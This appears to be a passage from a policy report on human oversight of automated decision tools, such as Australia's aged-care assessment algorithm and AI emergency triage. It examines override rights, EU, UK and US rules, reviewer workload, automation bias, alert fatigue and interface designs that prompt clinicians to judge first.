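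But rules can be wrong even when they are the same for everyone. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability at the start. A woman with dementia who can physically shower, but not safely without supervision, may count as independent. Every assessor in the country would then give her the same wrong level. The tool also repeatedly failed to flag urgent cases of motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly, and in June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

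A service can allow overrides and still limit arbitrary differences between assessors. It could require a short reason for each override, compare assessors who see similar people, and have a second clinician examine unusually large increases. The Australian department already records reasons and monitors overrides, so it has much of what this requires. This approach would take staff time and reduce consistency somewhat, but any remaining differences would at least have a recorded explanation.

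Requests for review rose sharply after the change. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. The department had finalised 606. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Liao's figures leave 65 finalised cases unaccounted for. Among the cases where the department either upheld or changed the decision, it changed more than half:

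132 ÷ (92 + 132) ≈ 59%

This figure differs from the tool's error rate because people who ask for a review are more likely to have received a wrong result than people who don't. It is also hard to tell how many wrong results went unchallenged. Applicants have to write to the department within 28 days of receiving the decision, which is difficult for someone with failing memory and no relative to help. Reviews also put some of the burden on the wrong person, because the assessor who noticed the problem has to accept the result and leave the older person to challenge it.

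### Correcting the inputs but not the result

From 29 June 2026, delegates could return a finished assessment to the assessor for changes. The assessor amends the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees the old and new results. According to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, finished assessments were locked before this change, even if someone later found a mistake in them. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround that spared the department from admitting a problem.

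The new function does fix one kind of error. If an assessor forgot to record a fall, she can add it and the level may rise. But the function doesn't help when every answer is correct and the algorithm gives too little weight to one of them. It may also tempt an assessor who is sure the level is wrong to adjust her answers until the algorithm produces the level she wants. The older person might get the right care, but the record would misstate their condition, and the department would be using distorted data to improve the algorithm. An open override records the assessor's disagreement separately from the facts about the person.

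On 2 July 2026 the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, announced plans for cases that the tool had not captured. Assessment organisations would refer them to the head of the department. The Inspector-General judged that this fell well short of letting clinicians override the result, and recommended that the government give them that power by the end of the year. On the same day the Senate passed an opposition bill that would restore the override, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. Aged Care Insite reported that the bill then stalled as the government moved to shut down debate.

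### What the Ombudsman found

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises a report on the tool published on 26 October 2026 by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that its public information did not adequately explain how answers turned into results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules behind them and give people a way to seek review. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

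The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that this testing and consultation predated both the current tool and the current law.

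The Ombudsman did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The report therefore supports the complaint that assessors had no way to correct errors, but not any estimate of how many errors there were. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. Such a law would be worth having even if the tool were usually right, because the department has no other quick way to help people who receive a wrong result.

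In late November a Senate committee reached a similar conclusion. Its interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors could override the algorithm. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) points out that an override would leave the software's flaws in place. If the algorithm underrates dementia, assessors would have to correct the same error for each person affected, and some would miss it.

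The department merely noted the Ombudsman's recommendation. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. Limiting the new route to exceptional circumstances could make it much narrower than an override, because an algorithm that underrates a common condition would get ordinary cases wrong.

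### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to the Australian rules. Annex III lists emergency healthcare patient triage as a high-risk use of AI, along with systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a close copy of the Australian tool might not be subject to the Act's duties even if it did the same harm.

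Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So even if the manufacturer supplies a working override button, the hospital must still give the nurse the authority to use it. An instruction to accept every recommendation would be very hard to reconcile with Article 26.

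Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases per shift, or a share of errors that reviewers should catch. A hospital could give its nurses full authority and 30 seconds per patient without breaching any numerical limit in the Act, although it would struggle to argue that the oversight was effective. The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias also offers less protection than it appears to, since training in how to evaluate AI output did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

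These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that year postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The second date covers devices that an independent body must check before sale, including most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

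An emergency triage tool classed as a medical device can fall under both headings. Under the Act, Annex III applies in addition to the product rules, so a tool on the list stays there even if it is a medical device. On that reading the earlier date applies, and a hospital buying one should plan for December 2027, even if the manufacturer argues for August 2028. Software that reorders a radiologist's list or sends alerts on a ward is usually not emergency triage, so the later date is more likely to apply. Systems on the market before the relevant date mostly come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

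Data protection law applies sooner and does not depend on whether the software counts as AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it much less safe for organisations to assume, as they used to, that a human signature took them outside this rule. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the lending decisions, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

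The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose nurses accept almost every recommendation. The triage level assigned by the software might count as the decision, even if the log records human approval. The hospital would then need a specific legal basis for using health data in this way, and patients would be entitled to human intervention and to contest the result. However, the judgment concerned credit, and it does not specify how closely a reviewer must follow a score before she is drawing strongly on it.

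In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". People affected by a significant decision of this kind can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A nurse who examines the patient and can change the triage level is clearly meaningfully involved, but a delegate who only checks that a form is filled in correctly probably is not. The Act lets ministers define the phrase more closely in regulations, but does not itself specify how much time or information the human needs.

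### What the FDA's guidance adds

The most relevant US rules concern the software more than the reviewer. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In guidance updated in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the view that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review.

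Most software that recommends a triage level at an emergency desk will therefore probably remain a regulated device. The FDA has recognised the problem facing a triage nurse with four minutes per patient, but its remedy is to examine the product more closely. The guidance doesn't require the hospital to give her more time or the authority to override, or specify how many minutes an independent review needs. American hospitals have to settle these matters in their own policies, along with who is liable when an override turns out badly.

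### Who may override, and in which direction

At an emergency desk, the nurse who has examined the patient should be able to change the level herself, with immediate effect. Requiring a senior colleague's approval sounds safer but would use up much of the time available for review. If nurses in the example department disagreed with one recommendation in ten and each approval took five minutes, they would spend two hours a day waiting for permission:

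240 × 0.10 × 5 = 120 minutes

If a telephone service's call handlers have no clinical training, they could have the authority to raise a caller's urgency when something worries them, while only a nurse could lower it.

The direction of the change matters at an emergency desk too, because a wrong reduction puts the patient herself at risk. In the earlier calculation, the nurses caught half of the AI's under-triage errors, but their own wrong reductions pushed the daily total up from 7.2 patients to about 8.3. Suppose a second clinician now had to agree to every reduction, and this cut the share of patients whose level the nurses wrongly lowered from 2% to 1%:

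7.2 − 3.6 + (232.8 × 0.01) ≈ 5.9

The nurses would now do more good than harm, and they could still raise a patient's level as freely as before. A second signature would also help a nurse resist pressure from colleagues to lower levels because the department is full.

This rule suits software that errs about equally often in both directions. It would work badly with the psychiatric chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, whose errors were nearly all over-triage. Almost all useful corrections would need a second signature, so nurses would probably stop making them. A hospital with such a system should adjust its cutoffs first. It should also compare which patients benefit when nurses raise a patient's urgency, since nurses in one study seemed readier to give white patients the benefit of the doubt.

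### Settling disputes and choosing the interim level

If the nurse can override the software on her own authority, the remaining disputes are between people. A doctor may think the nurse has overreacted, or a second nurse may not agree to lower the triage level. The department should name one senior clinician on each shift to settle these cases, and that person should look at the patient before deciding. The job should not go to whoever is responsible for freeing beds, because that person has a reason to prefer the lower level. The Australian referral plan has a similar weakness, because the cases would go to the head of the department that runs the tool and administers the programme's limited funds.

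Until someone settles the dispute, the patient should have the more urgent of the two levels. If the AI recommends level 3 for the grey, sweating patient and the nurse chooses level 2, he waits at level 2 even if a colleague objects. If the nurse wants to lower another patient from 2 to 3, that patient also stays at level 2 until a second clinician agrees. A time limit of perhaps ten minutes would keep disputes from dragging on. If nobody has looked at the patient by then, the more urgent level should stand.

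This interim rule leads to some over-triage, which would noticeably affect the queue in a department with many disputes. In an emergency department the over-triage lasts only minutes, but a review in aged care can take months, and 383 of the 989 Australian requests were still open in early June. If a new, lower level of care applied at once, a person who already receives care could lose some of it during the review, so the service should keep the existing care in place until the review ends. A new applicant has no existing care to keep, so the service could provide the level that the assessor recommends for a fixed period and decide in advance whether it will ever ask for the money back.

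The software has to carry out these rules. If the nurse's change appears in the notes but the queue still uses the AI's level, she has no authority in practice. Before the system goes live, staff should enter an override for a test patient and check that the patient's place in the queue changes on every screen colleagues use.

### When a patient or relative objects

Patients and relatives sometimes know a triage level is wrong before the staff do. A daughter may notice that her father is much more confused than he was an hour ago, while the nurse who triaged him is busy with someone else. Such observations matter most for illnesses that have no usable sign at the triage desk. In the example department, about two under-triaged patients a day have such an illness, and their families may be the first to see them get worse.

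Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, is a working model. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to act on her parents' concerns. Under the rule, staff ask patients or their families at least once a day whether the patient is getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different clinical team for an urgent review, and patients and families can contact that team directly. NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and 241 of them led to potentially life-saving changes in treatment. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the calls, but even a modest share of real emergencies would justify the effort.

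Hospitals designed the rule for patients already on a ward, so an emergency department would have to adapt it for the waiting room. A sign and a short spoken explanation could tell people who to approach if the patient gets worse or they think the triage level is wrong. Concern about the patient should be enough to start a review. People shouldn't have to argue that the AI made a mistake, and many won't know that the department uses AI, although the EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them.

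A clinician who did not set the original level should carry out that review. She should examine the patient and choose a level before looking at the earlier one or at the AI's recommendation, because either could anchor her judgement. She also needs the authority to move the patient up the queue straight away. If 2% of arrivals asked for a review and each took ten minutes, the example department would need about 48 minutes of a clinician's time a day:

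240 × 0.02 × 10 = 48 minutes

Patients who have come alone, speak little English or are already confused may most need a fresh examination, but they are unlikely to approach the desk to ask for one. Following the first part of Martha's Rule, staff should go round the waiting room at set intervals and ask everyone whether they feel worse, with an interpreter where necessary. Anyone who says yes should get the same fresh examination as a patient whose family has complained.

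## Setting the workload so that there is time to disagree

A nurse who has the authority to change a triage level also needs the time to do it. Accepting the AI's recommendation may take a few seconds, but to contest it she has to look at the patient again, ask another question or repeat a measurement, then enter a new level and perhaps explain it to a colleague. Meanwhile, nobody is assessing the next person in the queue. The number of patients she has to see in an hour therefore limits how often she can disagree, whatever the hospital's policy allows.

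### What a few extra minutes do to the queue

The example department's 240 daily arrivals average 10 an hour, and at four minutes each its one triage nurse can see 15. A standard formula for a queue with a single server gives the average wait before triage:

mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of arrivals per hour, μ is the number of patients the nurse can see per hour, and ρ is λ/μ, the share of her time that she spends with patients. At 10 arrivals an hour:

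(10/15) / (15 − 10) = 0.133 hours = 8 minutes

If she contests one recommendation in ten and spends two extra minutes each time, her average time per patient rises only from 4 minutes to 4.2, and μ falls to about 14.3.

| Arrivals per hour | Average wait if she contests nothing | Average wait if she contests one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 56 minutes | 206 minutes |

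At 10 arrivals an hour, the reviewer's care adds about two minutes to each patient's wait. At 14 an hour, she has four spare minutes an hour if she contests nothing, and just over one if she contests one case in ten. That leaves her almost no time to catch up after several patients arrive together, so the queue keeps getting longer.

At 18 arrivals an hour the formula doesn't apply, because patients arrive faster than she can see them. To keep up, she would have to cut her time with each patient from 240 seconds to 200. If measuring vital signs and typing always take 150 seconds, the time left for everything else, including judging the recommendation, would fall from 90 seconds to 50.

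These figures are steady-state averages, which a queue reaches only if conditions stay the same for long enough, so they overstate the waits in a short peak. A queue would need weeks of unbroken arrivals at that rate to build up to a 206-minute average. The formula also assumes that the time per patient varies a lot. If every patient took exactly the same time, the average wait would be half as long.

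Simple counting gives a fairer picture of a short peak. In two hours at 18 arrivals an hour, 36 patients arrive. A nurse who takes four minutes for each sees 30 and has six still waiting, or 24 minutes' work. If she contests one case in ten, she has just over seven waiting, or about 31 minutes' work. Even in a short peak, then, contesting cases adds about seven minutes to the wait for patients nobody has assessed yet, one of whom may be sicker than the patient she is re-examining.

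A reviewer can always shorten the queue by approving faster. According to reports in 2023, claim reviews at Cigna, an American health insurer, took an average of 1.2 seconds per case. Cigna defended its process, and the dispute later went to court. At that speed the triage nurse could approve a whole day's recommendations in under five minutes:

240 × 1.2 = 288 seconds

AI triage may not free the time nurses need to contest its recommendations. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, reviewed eight studies and concluded that such systems can reduce workload, but most of the results they list under that heading measure how accurately a model predicted outcomes, not how many minutes nurses saved. Even if the software saves a minute per patient, the nurse can use that minute to contest recommendations only if the hospital doesn't fill it with more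 patients.

### How time pressure affects reliance on advice

A hurried reviewer may also give the AI's answer more weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

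Researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a nurse would have chosen level 2, sees the AI's level 4 and settles on level 3, the weight is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that stays between 0 and 1. The experts' average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

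Greater reliance can be reasonable. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. But they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less.

Rosbach and colleagues counted reversals by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The countdown did not make the harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in each condition. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but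 19 cases per condition are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and the experiment had no group that did the task twice without advice. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown differs from the pressure of a heavy caseload.

Earlier findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time, and another in which they relied less. In a third, time limits made people anchor more strongly on an AI's predictions of students' performance, while research on shoppers' price judgements found no such effect. The effect probably depends on the task, particularly on how hard the advice is to check.

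The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 would change few triage levels by itself, since it would move the nurse's answer by about an eighth of a level if she and the AI were two levels apart. A busy shift may do more harm by stopping her from gathering evidence. The pathology experts had everything they needed in the image, whereas a triage nurse has to walk round the desk, feel the patient's pulse and ask about medicines. It may also matter whether she sees the patient or the AI's recommendation first. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched an image before the computer's marks appeared.

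### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The errors the nurse is there to catch are rare. In an eight-hour shift with 10 arrivals an hour, she sees 80 patients, and the AI under-triages two or three of them (80 × 0.03 = 2.4). If there is a usable clue for only 70% of these errors, as in the earlier example of a silent trial, she could catch fewer than two per shift.

People often miss things that rarely turn up, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites a laboratory experiment in which people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did.

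Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar drop in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary caseload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

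The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. One likely explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. A triage nurse with a full waiting room has one more reason to stop early.

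People can become less likely to notice a model's errors as the model gets more accurate. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, online participants looked for a letter T among Ls, aided by boxes they believed a machine learning model had drawn. The boxes were right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. People did better overall when the boxes were more accurate. But when a box surrounded an L, the 95% group noticed less often than the 50% group, even though anyone could see the error by reading the letter. When the model missed a T, participants were less likely to find it than people who searched without boxes.

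The participants were paid volunteers hunting for letters, so the size of the effect may be different among nurses. A hospital should still want the more accurate system. If nurses corrected half of the 7.2 daily under-triage errors, 3.6 would remain. If a better AI under-triaged only 1% of patients and the nurses, now less alert, corrected just 30% of those errors, fewer than two would remain:

240 × 0.01 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7

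More time per patient may not solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before people could answer. The researchers had more success with test cases that had known answers. Their 102 students, searching for a rare letter, found it more often when the researchers added 50 of these test cases and told them afterwards whether they had been right. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the test cases resembled the real targets.

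A department could use this by giving nurses a few practice patients per shift, based on the kinds of error its AI makes. Three practice cases of four minutes each would take 12 minutes, so they would have to fit into a quiet period. The department would also have to watch for nurses upgrading patients unnecessarily, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment, bursts of common targets led to more false alarms as well as more correct detections.

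### False alarms and the habit of dismissing them

Clinicians on hospital wards can get into the habit of dismissing alerts without reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. A clinician who does this overrides the software each time, but she isn't contesting its advice because she hasn't formed her own view of the patient.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show why the habit develops. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in 2026, tested a widely available model called ESMv2. Counted by hospital stay, 14.5% of the alerts were right. Counted by individual prediction, the figure was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. If each alert took two minutes to check, staff would spend 50 minutes to find one patient with sepsis:

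(24 + 1) × 2 = 50 minutes

Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or learned anything new from them.

Clinicians override some other alerts at very high rates. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites an older study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) states that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that false alarms can make overriding a habit that leads clinicians to overlook true warnings.

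An override can also be a sensible response. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). The most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement, as a careful doctor might before changing a prescription. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care, because an alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to ignore it.

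Better evidence comes from comparing staff who receive many alerts with staff who receive few. In a study of UK hospitals described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10. The busier nurses may have worked on more difficult wards, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

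More patients may die when clinicians dismiss true alerts. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a different sepsis system, TREWS, in five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Response times were not randomized, so other differences between the patients or their care may explain part of this gap.

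Sending fewer alerts is the most direct remedy. The 2025 review of drug safety describes a hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily. However, if designers reduce alerts by raising the risk threshold, the system can miss more patients. They should first remove duplicates and alerts about things staff already know.

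### What happens when software takes the routine calls

A telephone service can reduce its nurses' workload by letting software handle simple requests. Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent, which it is extending to eight sites, collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot, and gives a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

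The calls that still reach the nurses are likely to be harder. Suppose that 10 of every 100 callers have an urgent symptom and that all 10 still reach a nurse. They used to be 10 of her 75 calls (13%) and are now 10 of 26 (38%). If a routine call takes three minutes and an urgent one takes 12, her work changes as follows:

Before: 65 × 3 + 10 × 12 = 315 minutes

After: 16 × 3 + 10 × 12 = 168 minutes

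The number of calls has fallen by 65% but the work by only 47%, because the average call has grown from 4.2 minutes to about 6.5. Cutting staff by 65% would leave the nurses with less time per caller than they need. The nurses would also lose the easy calls that once gave them a short rest between difficult ones.

The new mix of calls should make urgent symptoms easier for the nurses to notice, because such symptoms are no longer so rare. But an urgent caller whom the agent treats as routine may never reach a nurse. Yesil gives the example of a slight fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. He recommends that health systems track patients' outcomes and the accuracy of escalation as well as the time saved. Duke could use some of the saved hours to have nurses listen to a sample of the calls that the agent did not pass on.

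### Protecting time for review

None of the laws discussed earlier sets a number of minutes per patient, so a hospital has to choose its own limits. Each way of protecting the nurse's time has drawbacks, and the example department can help to estimate their size.

A hospital could set a time floor, a minimum time allowed for each patient. This works best as a rule for planning shifts. Enforcing it by locking the accept button would make the nurse wait but wouldn't ensure that she reviewed the case, and forced delays did little to help people find rare targets. If the department planned for 4.5 minutes per patient instead of 4, and nurses used the extra time, the average wait at 10 arrivals an hour would rise from 8 minutes to 13.5. One nurse could then see only 13 patients an hour, so she would fall behind at 14 arrivals.

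A cap on reviews per hour limits the load directly. At 12 patients an hour, with one recommendation in ten contested, the nurse would spend about 50 minutes of each hour on triage and have ten left for interruptions:

12 × 4.2 = 50.4 minutes

The department should base the cap on how long a nurse takes per patient when she contests some recommendations. A cap based on four minutes per patient would allow 15 reviews an hour but leave her no time to contest any recommendation. With a cap of 12 and 18 arrivals an hour, six patients an hour would need someone else's attention.

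Adding a second nurse at peak times would shorten the queue the most. If two nurses each took half of the patients, the average wait at 14 arrivals an hour would fall from 206 minutes to about four, even with one case in ten contested. At 18 arrivals an hour, it would be about seven minutes. Covering four peak hours a day would take 1,460 nurse-hours a year, and the second nurse would often have to leave the treatment area when it was also busy.

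The second nurse should take her own patients. Having both nurses check the same case would use up the extra capacity, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on whether double-checking helps people find rare targets as inconclusive. Double-checking may still be worthwhile where the stakes are high and there is time, as in breast screening, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than a second reader.

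If the department can't afford more staff, it could give a full review only to selected patients. Suppose that 40% of patients got five minutes and the rest got three:

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 minutes

This would take slightly less time than giving everyone four minutes, but it would be worse for patients with a wrong triage level whom the department didn't select. If the department selected five of the day's seven under-triaged patients, the other two would get only the shorter review.

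*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payments in an American food-aid programme and illustrates the danger of letting software choose all the cases for review. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, while 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged all detectable errors, the figures were 21 and 27. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but ordinary review can find errors that the AI never flags.

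A triage department should therefore let nurses choose patients for full review, using the short list of signs that its software misses, and add a random sample of the remaining patients. It shouldn't rely on the AI's confidence to select patients, since the psychiatric chatbots' confidence was high for every emergency they missed.

The department also needs a rule for what happens when the nurse reaches the cap. Without one, she will probably work faster or leave new arrivals unassessed. The software could notify the shift leader when arrivals exceed the cap, so that the nurse doesn't have to admit she is falling behind. The shift leader would send a second nurse. If nobody were free, the triage nurse would use her spare ten minutes an hour to look quickly at each extra patient, and would move anyone who looked seriously ill straight to level 1 or 2. The others would get the AI's level provisionally,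 and the log would mark it as unreviewed.

In a two-hour peak at 18 arrivals an hour, this would leave 12 patients without a full review. At the AI's usual error rate, it would under-triage one such patient in about every three peaks (12 × 0.03 = 0.36). The reviews would also take a long time to catch up. Twelve patients need about 50 minutes of work, but once arrivals fell back to 10 an hour, the nurse would have only 18 spare minutes in each hour:

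50.4 ÷ 18 = 2.8 hours

Some provisional levels would then stand for nearly three hours unless a second nurse helped to clear the backlog. The department should set a much shorter limit, perhaps 30 minutes, and treat a missed limit as a staffing failure that managers have to fix. The nurse should not have to approve the remaining levels unseen to meet it.

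## Choosing when the recommendation appears and what form it takes

Even a nurse with the time and authority to disagree may not form her own view of a patient if the AI's recommended triage level is already on the screen when the patient arrives. Designers can delay the recommendation, hide it until she asks for it, or replace it with a question. Researchers have compared several of these designs, though rarely with triage nurses, and different designs did better in different settings.

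### Five ways to present one recommendation

Take the grey, sweating patient from the first example. The AI rates him level 3, and he should be level 2.

If the AI's recommendation appears first, the nurse opens the patient's record and sees level 3 beside his vital signs. She accepts or changes it. The log records only the AI's level and her final one, so nobody can tell later what she would have chosen alone. This is usually the fastest design, but she may anchor on 3, or look at the patient only to confirm it.

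When the reviewer answers first, she sees the vital signs and an empty box, but not the AI's recommendation. She might enter level 2, see the AI's level 3, and then keep or revise her answer. The log then holds her first answer, the AI's recommendation and her final answer, which are enough to calculate the weight of advice and to compare her unaided accuracy with the AI's. Such records could have helped to show whether the nurses who often agreed with the AI in the three-department study were simply better clinicians. The extra entry takes a few seconds, and a disagreement takes longer. The reviewer may also defend her first answer when the AI is right, or, if hurried, enter any number just to see the AI's.

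When the AI gives its recommendation only on request, the reviewer sees a button to ask for it. The log records whether and when she pressed it, and the design adds no time if she doesn't. She will probably press it only when she is unsure, so the AI can't help with the patients she is confidently wrong about.

A fourth design shows the AI's level only when it differs from the reviewer's. She enters level 2 and sees a message that the AI has chosen 3. If they had agreed, she would have gone straight to the next patient, which saves reading time. The software still calculates a level for every patient, so the log is as complete as before. But she may take the absence of a message as confirmation when she and the AI have made the same mistake. And when she is right and the AI is wrong, as here, the message may prompt her to change a correct answer.

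The last design gives her information without a recommendation. The screen arranges the measurements, marks the abnormal ones and shows which are getting worse. She has to read all this and decide the level herself, and the log contains only her level unless the software also calculates one in the background. But a tidy display of normal measurements can draw her attention away from his colour, which the screen doesn't show.

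### What happens when people answer first

Doctors used cognitive forcing long before AI advice. Examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that the doctor must first exclude an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

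When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of the answers followed it if the suggestion appeared immediately, and 48% if the design included one of the three forcing steps. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI at all chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that bad advice had cost:

(27 − 8) ÷ (49 − 8) ≈ 46%

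Across all the meals, however, the two groups did about equally well (57% and 56%, against 42% without AI). The forcing steps presumably also led people to reject some good suggestions. The three steps did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the participants who did best against wrong suggestions also tended to trust and like the system less. A hospital that picks the version nurses prefer may therefore pick the one that protects patients least. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly improved with these designs on the complete task, which included finding the best replacement.

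Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, while the other eight recorded their own findings before the AI's appeared.

Radiologists who saw the AI's flags immediately reported the flagged findings 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Almost all of this difference came from findings that did not need immediate care. For those that did, the figures were 67% and 65%, and the researchers suggest that the radiologists put more effort into these urgent findings. Answering first took no measurable extra time. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, but individual speeds varied so much that a difference could easily go undetected in a small group.

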